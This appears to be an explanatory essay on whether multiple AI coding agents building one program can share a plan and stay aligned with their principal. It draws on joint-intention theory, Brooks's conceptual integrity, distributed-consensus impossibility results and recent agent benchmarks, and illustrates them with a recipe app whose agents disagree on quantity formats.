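# Perfect Alignment and Shared Plans Among AI Agents Building One Software Project

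## What it means for AI agents to share a plan

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It reads files, uses tools such as a text editor or a command line, receives the results as text and then chooses its next step. Several agents can now work at the same time on one codebase, the source files of a program, for the same person or organisation, called the principal. The parts they write separately have to fit one design, and the whole program has to do what the principal asked for. Whether agents could ever manage this perfectly, and how reliably current ones manage it, are largely empirical questions, but the answers depend on what counts as agreement and as a plan. Philosophers and computer scientists developed most of the concepts needed here before coding agents existed, for people and for much simpler programs, and software engineers had met a version of the problem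 in the 1960s.

### How several agents work on one codebase

*How Claude Code works*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a typical agent, which the company sells to programmers. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the error messages, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. Everything it takes into account must fit into its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. The window holds the request, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. When the window is nearly full, the surrounding software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step that developers call compaction. The summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules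 in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session.

Two agents share only the information that reaches both of their context windows. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature, still experimental and off by default, in which one session acts as lead and starts the others. Each teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user, so a teammate learns what the user said there only if the lead repeats it. Teammates run on the lead's model unless the user or a setting names another. A team may therefore consist of copies of one model that have very different information. The agents coordinate through messages and a shared task list, with a file lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

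Agents that edit the same file in the same folder can overwrite each other's work. Developers often avoid this by giving each agent its own copy of the repository, which contains the codebase and its history of changes. Because the copies are separate, one agent's half-finished edits don't disrupt the others, but the others can't see those edits either. Someone later has to merge the copies, combining their changes into one version.

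*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents. Each agent receives the description of one feature and works in its own isolated environment. It cannot see the other's assignment, but it can send free-text messages, which appear in the partner's prompt at the next step. When both have finished, the experimenters merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features on the merged code. The merge may fail because both agents changed the same lines in ways that the merging tool cannot combine, which is a textual conflict. In a semantic conflict, the changes merge without error but do not work together, and only a test that exercises the parts jointly can reveal the problem.

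### A recipe app built by three agents

Suppose a woman asks for an app where she can keep her family's recipes and make one shopping list for several dishes. Three agents divide the work. The storage agent writes the part that saves recipes in a database. The interface agent writes the layer the rest of the program uses to request and receive recipes. The screen agent writes the pages she will see, including the shopping list.

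The storage agent stores an ingredient's quantity as a number, such as 200, and its unit in a separate field. The interface agent passes quantities on as text, such as "200", because text could also hold "a pinch". The screen agent expects numbers. Each agent then tests its own part. The storage tests save 200 and read 200 back. The interface tests request a recipe and check that the text "200" arrives. The screen tests give the shopping list sample recipes that the screen agent made up, with quantities as numbers, and check that 200 grams of flour and another 200 grams add up to 400 grams.

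All the tests pass, and the merge produces no textual conflict because the agents worked in different files. Then she picks two cakes for Sunday, and her list shows 200200 grams of flour. In JavaScript, the usual programming language of web pages, the plus sign adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text end to end. It would be hard to say which part is faulty, because changing either the interface or the screen would fix the problem equally well.

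### Agreement with the person, agreement with each other, and a coherent product

Alignment with the principal means that the agents' work and conduct match what she wants, including what she left unsaid. Alignment between agents means that they act on compatible beliefs about the goal, the design and who does what. Here, an agent "believes" that quantities are numbers if it writes code and messages that assume they are; the word implies nothing about an inner life. Conceptual integrity means that the software's parts follow one consistent set of design ideas. In the story of the flour, the interface and screen agents held incompatible beliefs, and the principal got a list she could not shop from. But a project can have any one of these three without having all of them.

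Suppose the agents do discuss quantities and agree that storage will keep numbers, the interface will send text, the shopping list will turn the text back into numbers, and the print page will use its own format. Each agent knows what the others will do, so the flour totals are correct. The agents are aligned with each other, but the app is still a patchwork of formats, and it rejects her grandmother's "pinch of salt", which none of them thought to ask about.

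The agents could also disagree as before, and a fourth agent could then rewrite their work so that every quantity is a number of grams. The product would then have conceptual integrity, even though its three original builders never agreed on the design and a home cook who measures in cups and pinches did not want it.

Agents can be aligned with the principal without agreeing with each other only if she wants less. Suppose she asked only for a mock-up with one sample recipe to show her sister that evening, and does not care how it works inside. The version with numbers in one place and text in another then gives her exactly what she wanted, but only because nobody will shop from it. A person who wants a program that works and can grow also implicitly wants parts that fit together and a design that a later developer can follow. In lasting software, disagreement between agents therefore tends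 to fail the principal too, but even complete agreement between them does not assure her that they understood her.

Appleton (2026), in *One Developer, Two Dozen Agents, Zero Alignment*, argues that most of the context a team needs is in people's heads and not in the codebase: the budget, the product vision, what users told the designers, what the organisation built before. She was presenting a shared-planning tool made by her own group at GitHub, which gave her a reason to stress the gap, though her point does not depend on the tool. Her talk also shows that the agents' principal may be a whole team that has yet to agree on what to build and why, so there is no single wish for the agents to match. Margaret-Anne Storey, whose scheme Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments*, uses "intent debt" for what accumulates when a project's documents capture its goals and constraints poorly. She distinguishes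 it from technical debt, which is in the code, and from cognitive debt, the loss of understanding among the people who maintain the code.

### Perfect and reliable

Perfect alignment means that the agents never diverge in any run. Reliable alignment means that they succeed above a stated rate under stated conditions. For example, three agents of a given model, working on a given kind of task with a fixed budget of steps, might be required to produce a merged program that passes its joint tests in at least 95 out of 100 runs.

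No number of successful runs can establish a claim of perfection, which a single failure would refute. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Three hundred runs without a fault are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of one in a hundred. Experiments can only provide evidence of reliability, so establishing perfection would require a proof that the system's design rules out divergence.

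A rate also needs a unit, because agents that look excellent when one counts the connections between their parts can look mediocre when one counts whole projects. If a project has twenty connections and each has a 99 per cent chance of fitting, independently of the rest, the chance that all twenty fit is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent.

Khatua and colleagues make claims of the right form, counting a success only when the merged code passes the tests for both features and reporting 95 per cent confidence intervals for their rates. They also give both features to a single agent and call the difference in results the coordination gap. This comparison separates trouble in working together from trouble in programming. Passing tests is still only a proxy for alignment with a principal, because tests check only what somebody thought to write down.

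### What makes a plan shared

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules but are not a team. Two coding agents that follow the same style guide and stay out of each other's files are much like these drivers. To share a plan, they also need a common goal, a division of work whose parts fit together, and some commitment from each agent to the whole. Three accounts explain these requirements differently.

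The philosopher Michael Bratman builds it from the plans of individuals. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts from the fact that human plans are usually partial. Someone decides to visit her sister in Boston next month and leaves open how she will get from the airport to the house. The plan puts her under pressure to fill in the means in good time, to avoid options that conflict with it, and not to reopen the question without new information. For two people to share an intention to travel to Boston, Bratman proposes five conditions:

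- Each intends that the two of them travel there.
- Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention, which excludes throwing the other into the trunk of a car.
- Each intends that they travel by way of sub-plans that mesh, and that each respond to what the other does.
- Each one's intention persists, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

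Sub-plans mesh when they can all be carried out together. They need not be alike, and the travellers may even have different reasons for going. Nor do sub-plans need to mesh from the outset. In lecture slides on the theory, Bratman remarks that the intention to make them mesh can frame the bargaining through which people make them compatible. In the recipe app, the plan to send text and the plan to add up whatever arrives do not mesh, although each would have worked with another partner. Bratman claims that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, but he leaves open whether they are necessary and allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. He has people in mind, but the allowance matters for language models because one can ask whether something in the agents serves this function without first settling whether they have intentions as people do.

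A shared plan can work at first and later fail because one partner has learned something. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with a convoy of two drivers, in which A leads and B follows until he knows his way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he must give up the goal, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away. Trouble can arise even if neither learns anything, because B may mistake an ordinary turn for a sign that A has given up, and A may worry that B will make this mistake.

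Their remedy is what they call a weak goal. Agent x has p as a weak goal, relative to partner y, in any one of three situations:

WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)]
 ∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))]
 ∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

BEL stands for what an agent believes, GOAL for what it wants and MB for what the two agents mutually believe; ◇ means "at some point" and □¬p means that p will never be true. Agent x has the weak goal if it does not yet believe p is achieved and wants it achieved, believes p is achieved and wants both agents to know, or believes p is impossible and wants both to know. Two agents are jointly committed to p when they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it, and continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal. This lasts until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the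 reason for it has gone. Levesque and colleagues derive a duty to communicate from this definition. An agent that privately finds that the goal is achieved or impossible may stop pursuing it, but must then let its partner know. According to reading notes on the 1991 paper that MIT OpenCourseWare published, the team must also be told if the goal becomes irrelevant.

Current tools automate a small part of this duty. In Anthropic's agent teams, the software notifies the lead when a teammate stops and includes its final answer, or the error text if it failed because of an interface error. The other teammates can check the task list, but according to the documentation, teammates sometimes fail to mark finished work as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. The software doesn't automatically notify anyone when an agent changes its mind. If the interface agent starts with numbers and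 switches to text halfway through, the screen agent finds out only if someone messages it or it reads the code.

The logic also assumes conditions that language models don't meet. Its agents have consistent beliefs, know their own beliefs and goals perfectly, and have a channel through which they can always reach mutual belief eventually. A coding agent whose software has just compacted its context may no longer have the text in which it made a promise. Some of the logic's demands may also be stronger than joint action requires. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows by example that joint behaviour can occur without common belief in the standard sense, and replaces it with a weaker variant tied to the agents' actions.

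Software projects seldom begin with a complete plan, and *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) gives the fullest treatment of incomplete plans. In its main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs the details of the other's dish, but they cannot both use the only pan at once, and they must share the details of the dessert. A group has a SharedPlan when its members mutually believe in a method for the task (called a "recipe", even outside cooking), each intends that the whole task be done and that the others succeed in their parts, and individual or joint plans exist for those parts. Any of these elements may be incomplete at a given moment. The plan becomes more complete as the agents reason and talk, and less complete if one of them turns out to be unable to do its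 part.

Grosz and Kraus offered their definitions as a specification for designers, who they insisted must build in the capacity to collaborate from the start because they cannot add it later. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, an early system that followed this approach. Its builders used joint intentions as the basic unit of teamwork and the resulting commitments to guide communication. Today, designers often add collaboration to existing systems. For their experiments, Khatua and colleagues added a messaging tool to OpenHands, an open-source agent framework not designed for cooperation between agents. Whether the agents keep each other informed depends on habits the models acquired in training and on their instructions.

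Nobody can read off a language model's commitments as the logic presupposes, but agents leave messages, files and code. The three accounts translate into conditions that an observer can check there:

- Questioned separately, the agents name the same goal and the same division of work, and both fit the principal's request.
- Wherever two parts meet, the agents have settled what passes between them or have marked the point as open, and they close it before either builds on it.
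- Each agent's code does what the agent announced.
- An agent that finishes, fails or changes course tells those whose work depends on it in time for them to react.
- If a partner's part runs into trouble, an agent helps or adapts its own.
- The merged parts work together in joint tests.

The recipe app fails the second condition. Meeting all the conditions is good evidence of a shared plan but not proof, since two copies of one model may both choose numbers out of the same habit, without any agreement. An experimenter could tell the difference by changing one agent's instructions midway and seeing whether the other adjusts. Formal approval can also mislead. When a teammate in Anthropic's system submits a plan to the lead, the software approves it on arrival, without the lead reviewing it, so the approval doesn't show that anyone compared two plans.

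### Brooks and the case for few designers

Parts can work together and still make a bad design. The app whose agents agreed on several formats for one quantity could satisfy most of these conditions, but a developer who later added a unit converter would have to learn every format. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, called conceptual integrity the most important consideration in system design. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he points to the cathedral of Reims, where eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to keep to one plan. Most European cathedrals mix the styles of successive builders. Brooks would rather omit a good feature than include many good ideas that do not belong together.

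Brooks's reason is ease of use. A system helps only if its functions save people more time than they spend learning it and looking things up, and people learn fastest when every part reflects the same ideas. He concludes that a design must come "from one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". But finishing on schedule takes many people, so he separates architecture, the complete specification of what the user deals with, from implementation, how the builders make it work. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and many different mechanisms can implement it. He grants that implementers and users often have new ideas about the architecture, but he would leave out those that do not fit its basic concepts. He makes the architect the user's agent, so one role is responsible for both the product's coherence and how well it serves the user.

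Brooks supports this with a mistake of his own. The architecture manager for the operating system OS/360 had ten people to write the specifications and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave him the job. The work was three months late and of much lower quality, and Brooks estimates that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's testimony about one project, with no comparison case, but Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, calls the lesson perhaps the most enduring one he took from the book. Fowler also recalls Brooks's point that if everyone in a group of n may need to talk to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 3 pairs for three agents and 435 for thirty.

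Systems in which a planner agent divides the work among worker agents resemble Brooks's arrangement, though the resemblance is weakest on the idea of "one mind". Copies of a model share their training, which may make them agree on many small choices, but each works from different text, and a planner can lose details of its own design through compaction. An AI architect therefore depends even more than a human one on a written specification that every worker reads. In the recipe app, one line of specification stating how a quantity passes from storage to screen and what happens to "a pinch" would have given all three agents the same design.

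## Theory of agreement between agents

In the recipe app, each of three agents wrote a part that passed its own tests, and the shopping list still showed 200200 grams of flour. The verification researcher Gopinathan describes this kind of failure formally in *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a post on kirancodes.me. He begins with the user's prompt P (his example is also an app to track recipes) and gathers every program consistent with it into a set:

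Φ(P) = {φ : φ is a program consistent with P}

The set is large, because a short request in English leaves most decisions open. Several agents working at once produce parts φ₁, …, φₙ, and these must satisfy a joint condition:

∃φ ∈ Φ(P) such that, for every i, φᵢ refines φ

Roughly, a part refines a program if it fills in some of the program's details and contradicts none of its decisions. For the recipe app, Φ(P) includes one program that passes quantities as numbers throughout and another that passes them as text and converts them back to numbers before adding. The screen agent's part refines the first, and the interface agent's part refines the second. Each part therefore fits some acceptable program, which is all the agents' separate tests could check, but no single acceptable program fits every part.

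Gopinathan calls this a case of distributed consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to settle on one value. He infers that the field's impossibility theorems apply to coding agents however intelligent they become, against colleagues who would rather wait a few months for better models. He also argues that a prompt can't be precise enough to leave only one possible program, because only a programming language is that precise. He is right about whole programs, but agents need to agree only on the choices that more than one part depends on. For example, the storage agent can pick any database as long as its code returns quantities in the expected form. A page of specification may settle most of the shared choices in advance. The agents have to settle the unforeseen ones as they work, usually by sending messages.

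### The coordinated attack

Suppose the interface agent proposes, halfway through, to switch quantities from numbers to text. The screen agent would have to start converting text at the same time, because the app breaks if only one of them changes its code. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, study an old problem with the same structure. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They would win if they attacked together, but either would lose alone. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack unless sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

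Two generals, A and B, want to attack together, and neither will attack alone. A sends B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B does not know whether A received the acknowledgement, and realises that A would not attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Halpern and Moses turn this regress into a proof by induction that the generals cannot agree to attack, even if every message arrives. If no message arrives, B does not know of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that k delivered messages are never enough but k + 1 would be. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general attacks alone, the receiver must attack even if it did not arrive. This means k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

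What they lack is common knowledge. If Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ, and E²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it, then common knowledge of φ requires all the levels at once:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of "she knows that he knows", and a delivered message adds at most one. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who follow a correct protocol for a coordinated attack have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also prove that if messages may fail to arrive, no fact becomes common knowledge unless it would have without any messages. The same holds if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay. If a message without a timestamp takes either no time or exactly ε seconds to arrive, each further level takes another ε seconds, so the pair never attains common knowledge, however small ε is.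 All practical systems have some such uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking neither computers nor people can attain common knowledge of a new fact.

### Weaker knowledge and repeated messages

Halpern and Moses explain that people and computers manage to coordinate because most coordination requires less than common knowledge. Common knowledge corresponds to exactly simultaneous action. If everyone only has to act within ε seconds of the others, ε-common knowledge is enough. This means that, within an interval of ε seconds, each member comes to know both the fact and that the group has ε-common knowledge of it. A broadcast that reaches everyone within a known interval provides it. If everyone only has to act at some point, the group needs only eventual common knowledge, which reliable messages can provide however long they take to arrive. With timestamped common knowledge, each member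 knows the fact when its own clock shows a given time, and numbered phases of the work can serve as the clock.

Coding agents rarely have to act in the same second. The interface and screen agents can edit their code an hour apart if both changes are in place when someone merges them. A rule such as "from the fourth merge on, quantities are text" is close to timestamped common knowledge. But if messages may never arrive, no protocol can guarantee even that both generals will eventually attack if one does.

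These results assume that the generals never attack unless a message has arrived. Agents that share facts from the start are better off. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and designers can give processors similar knowledge before they join a system. In a coding team, standing instructions can provide this shared knowledge if every agent loads the same version. Shared memory also helps. In the model of Halpern and Moses, the levels of knowledge collapse into one if all processors draw their knowledge from a common memory. A shared repository approaches this only while agents keep rereading it, because each agent acts on the copy in its context window.

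Agents that cannot be certain of acting together can still make a mismatch unlikely. Suppose each message independently has a 0.1 probability of being lost. The interface agent sends n copies of its announcement and then changes its code whether or not any arrive, and the screen agent changes its own code if at least one copy arrives. The two end up mismatched only if every copy is lost, which has probability 0.1ⁿ.

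| Copies sent | Chance that none arrives | Chance of at least one mismatch in 1,000 such decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | practically 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |

If copies are lost independently, each additional copy cuts the risk tenfold, though the risk never reaches zero. But if compaction removes the whole announcement from the screen agent's context in one case out of 500, no matter how many copies arrived, the failure rate cannot fall below 1 in 500.

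### Consensus when one agent may stop

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one process may stop without warning. The result holds although the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. Messages may take arbitrarily long, and processes may run at any speed. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and they cannot tell a dead process from a slow one. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1. Agreement means that all processes that decide choose the same value, both values are possible outcomes, and at least one process eventually decides.

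The proof constructs a run that never ends. A state is open if both outcomes are still possible, and at least one starting state must be open. If none were, one could take a starting state that leads to 0 and change the processes' initial values one at a time until reaching one that leads to 1. At some step, changing a single process's value would flip the outcome. But that process might be dead from the beginning, and the others would then reach the same decision whatever its value was, which contradicts the flip.

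The last step of the proof shows that the system can always move from one open state to another and still deliver its oldest waiting message. If it could not, then at some point the outcome would depend on which of two steps came first. Steps by different processes give the same result in either order, so both steps would have to belong to one process. But the other processes must be able to decide even if that process has stopped, without learning which step it took first. They could then reach the same decision in either case, which contradicts the assumption that the outcome depends on the order. An unlucky schedule can therefore keep the protocol open forever, and in the run that Fischer and colleagues construct, every message arrives and no process stops.

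Gopinathan states the theorem as ruling out any deterministic protocol that ensures consensus "in bounded time". The original is stronger, since such a protocol cannot guarantee a decision even in unlimited time. However, the theorem establishes only that an endless run is possible, not how often one occurs.

The assumptions of Fischer and colleagues' theorem only partly fit coding agents. Gopinathan points out that a message waits until its recipient finishes reasoning or its command returns, and that nobody can put a limit on that wait. Agents also crash, for example by starting a script that never ends or by killing their own process. He often sees agents undo each other's design decisions in a loop, so they stay busy without settling anything. But the software around an agent usually has a clock, can cut off a long command, and can detect and restart an agent that has died, all of which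 the theorem excludes. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, whereas the theorem covers deterministic processes. Finally, the theorem rules out the trivial protocol that always chooses 0, but in software a fixed choice like this often works well. For example, agents don't need to negotiate how to represent quantities if a standing rule says they are always numbers.

### Traitors and misunderstandings

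In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease consider components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. In their story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order he sent. With unsigned messages, this is possible if and only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so an army needs at least 3f + 1 generals to withstand f traitors.

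Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which of the other two is the traitor. If it is Lieutenant 2, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. If it is the commander, who sent the lieutenants different orders, Lieutenant 2 will retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants will disagree if Lieutenant 1 attacks.

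Gopinathan gives the condition for consensus as n > 3f + 1, which would require five generals to withstand one traitor, when four are enough. He then gives the correct bound, stating that consensus is impossible if more than (n − 1)/3 agents misunderstand the prompt. He does not mention that this bound applies only when messages are unsigned. Lamport and colleagues solve the problem for any number of traitors when messages are signed and nobody can forge them.

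His more interesting proposal is to treat an agent that misunderstands the prompt as a traitor, technically a Byzantine fault. The analogy is loose, because traitors do damage by telling different people different things, whereas an agent that has honestly misread a request will normally tell everyone the same thing. If all the agents post their readings on one reliable list and apply the same rule to it, such as taking the most common reading, they will agree however many of them are wrong. They may still agree on the wrong reading, because copies of one model may share a mistake, and a vote would then confirm it. The analogy also doesn't fit the recipe app, where no agent misread the request, since it allowed both numbers and text.

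Gopinathan concedes that voting is mostly a theoretical device here, because there are so many possible programs. He recommends tests, static analysis and verification, which turn a hidden misreading into a visible failure that the agent can correct. This seems the most useful part of the analogy, though a test can expose a misreading only if whoever wrote the test did not share it.

### Ways round the theorems

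Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of consensus in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing or less strict requirements, and researchers have pursued both.

The simplest step is to limit waiting. In the model of partial synchrony, which Gopinathan credits to Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, message delays have upper bounds, and consensus becomes solvable but requires more messages. However, a timeout can lead agents to mistake a slow agent for a crashed one. If the lead gives up on the storage agent after ten minutes and reassigns its task, but the agent was only running a slow set of tests, two agents are now writing the same part. A longer limit makes this rarer but delays the response to every real crash.

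A failure detector is a service that reports which processes seem to be alive. Gopinathan writes that Chandra and Toueg proved consensus becomes possible with such a detector, even an unreliable one, and he suggests giving agents a tool for checking on one another. A list of running processes would help, but a process can be alive while its agent is stuck in an endless command or has stopped working on the codebase. Checking for recent changes to the code would catch more of these cases, though it would also raise false alarms about agents that are still reading.

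Randomness can break a deadlock. Suppose two agents keep reverting each other's choice of format, and after every clash each tosses its own coin to decide whether to give way. The dispute ends when exactly one of them gives way, which happens half the time, so the chance that it is still unresolved after ten rounds of tosses is 1 in 1,024. The agents will eventually settle it with probability 1, but no fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to be enough.

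Signatures prevent agents from misreporting what other agents said. Lieutenant 2 cannot falsely claim that the commander ordered a retreat if he has to show the signed order. Coding agents can get much of this benefit by reading the lead's instruction in a protected shared file instead of relying on a teammate's paraphrase. Real signatures require someone to manage the keys, and they prove only who wrote a message, so an agent that misreads the request will still sign its mistaken version.

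Most projects rely on one authoritative repository, often with a planner or a person who decides what goes in. This puts all decisions in a single order, so two incompatible ones cannot both stand. Gopinathan objects that this doesn't remove the conflict, because once one design is in the repository, the other agents have to redo work that assumed a different design and lose some of it. The coordinator can also become a bottleneck. If it crashes, the other agents must wait or choose a successor, which is another consensus problem. Even so, for a small team, some rework is usually better than an open-ended dispute.

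### When every part is right and the whole is wrong

Agents can agree on every point they discuss and still produce something that does not work. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Tote AI, describes two ways this happens. The agents may lack a fact they need, or they may have all the facts but in pieces that do not fit together.

The main theorem deals with missing facts. Let Ω(x) be what an agent observes when the world is in state x, and let C(x) be the set of actions that are valid in that state. The agent can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every observation y,

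⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x with Ω(x) = y.

All the states that look the same to the agent must have at least one valid action in common. An agent that sees no difference between two states will do the same thing in both, so its action has to be right in both. If k states look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, the agent's chances of success across the k states add up to at most 1, even if it chooses at random, so in at least one state its chance is at most 1/k. Neither longer reasoning nor discussion among agents who together have seen nothing more raises this limit.

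The condition is easier to satisfy than it may appear. An interface agent that cannot see the screen code does not know whether the screen expects numbers or text, but it could send both in separate fields, or ask. The flour error happened because one agent lacked information that another had seen. Heng notes that when a team fails this way, the fault lies in its protocol and the theorem does not apply.

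Parts can also clash even when every agent has the information it needs. Suppose the storage code must use the same units as the interface, the interface must use the same units as the screen, and a conversion routine requires the screen and the storage to use different units. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. Heng applies to agents a theorem from database research that checking overlapping parts in pairs is enough exactly when the overlaps form a tree. The recipe app is a chain from storage to interface to screen, so a check at each handoff would have been enough. If the screen also read directly from storage, the overlaps would form a loop, and pairwise checks would no longer be guaranteed to catch every clash.

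Shared limits cause a similar problem. If two agents share a budget of 10, each may see that spending 6 is allowed, and together they spend 12. Heng concludes that such a limit needs either software that tracks the total and refuses any excess, or a fixed quota for each agent.

Heng reports ten studies, some with agents and others with simulations or existing data. The cleanest test of the main theorem asked gpt-6-sol to name the current version of a parameter from a log of 60 events, in which three teams committed, reverted and reapplied changes to it. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three answers fit the log equally well, and the model got between 12 and 17 tasks right, whether it reasoned longer, worked in two roles or took a majority vote. Adding a sentence that stated the current version brought it back to 40 out of 40. Heng built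 the hidden-event tasks so that no reasoning could identify the right answer, so the result illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often such a fact is missing in real projects. In a companion study, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, answered 76 of 80 tasks as if the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong.

In another experiment, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands each time. Showing the agents a live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but surprisingly, four of five runs still exceeded the limit. Software that refused the 21st command necessarily stopped every run at 20. The sample was small, with five runs per condition.

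Heng also had agents match terms between several vocabularies. A single agent that saw all the candidate matches left no hidden contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw one pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 merged results contained a contradiction that no pairwise check detected. A check of the whole network removed all nine, but the agents deleted 47 matches in the process, and average accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

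In one test, customer-service agents under ordinary checks acted in 10 of 10 episodes on a figure that had changed since they read it. A coding agent that read an interface file an hour ago runs the same risk. The remedy is to record everything an agent relied on and check that it is still current before accepting the agent's change. Heng injected these failures deliberately, and most of the agent experiments used one model, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary software projects. In several of the studies, a conventional tool that already tracked the relevant information did as well as Heng's system.

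### What identical copies can settle without messages

Agents need fewer messages if they would make the same choices anyway. Two copies of a model have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Given identical text and no random sampling, they should in principle produce the same output, and so agree on a format without communicating. Random sampling makes agreement less likely. If each of three copies independently chooses a numeric format with probability 0.9 and a text format otherwise, all three match with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 per cent. Differences between their context windows can reduce agreement further.

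Sameness becomes an obstacle when agents have to do different things. Zhang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, mentions copies of one AI model started from the same prompt as an example of agents that must agree on distinct roles before they can begin a joint task. A shared random number does not help by itself, because every copy sees the same value. Private random choices help, but often fail at the first attempt. If three copies each pick one of three tasks at random, they cover all three with probability 3!/3³, or 22 per cent, and otherwise have to notice the clash and try again. Zhang examines how fast the probability of failure can decrease as such agents make more use of a noisy channel. A coding team has an easier solution, because the software that starts the agents can give each one a number and the common prompt can assign a task to each number.

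### The cost of the best joint plan

Designers could try to avoid negotiation by working out in advance what each agent should do in every situation. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and acts on its own history, and the team earns a common reward that depends on all the agents' actions. Heng cites a 2002 proof by Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein that solving these decision processes is NEXP-complete. This places them among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess a solution and then check it. No algorithm can solve every such decision process in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

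Suppose two agents each act five times, choosing between two actions each time and receiving one of two possible observations after every action. A complete plan for one agent must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ such plans, about two billion, and 2⁶² pairs of plans. Algorithms can skip many of these pairs, but not enough in the worst case. But this worst-case result applies to finding the optimal plan. A team building a recipe app needs only an adequate plan, and its members can communicate as they work.

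### Guarantees and success rates

None of these theorems prevents a team from producing a working program in 95 of 100 runs, or in 9,999 of 10,000. Most of them show that agents cannot guarantee coordination over a channel that may lose messages, termination without clocks or randomness when an agent may crash, or agreement without signatures when a third or more of the agents are traitors. Heng's 1/k limit is the only one that caps a success rate directly, and it no longer applies once someone supplies the missing fact. Gopinathan is right that greater intelligence does not remove such limits, but it could make failures much rarer, since a better model may state its assumptions earlier, reread the repository more often and write better tests.

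Designers who give up some guarantees can still keep others. If every change must pass an automatic check that both sides of a connection use the same type for quantities, no mismatch between those types can enter the repository, however badly the agents communicate. But the check may reject every change they submit, so it does not guarantee that they will finish. It also covers only what its author thought to check, so a repository that passes could still mix up grams and ounces.

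## Theory of perfect alignment with a person's intent

Even if the three agents building the recipe app agreed on every design decision, they would still have to build what the woman wanted. She did not specify in her request whether the shopping list should leave out what is already in her cupboard, or whether her sister may change the recipes or only read them.

### What the request leaves out

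Another woman could type the same request and want the opposite on both points, and agents that see only the text cannot tell the two apart. Ten open questions with two possible answers each leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different apps that fit the request. If the agents guess each answer independently with a 90 per cent chance of being right, their chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. They could ask the user instead, but they would have to think of the right ten questions, and she would have to know the answers.

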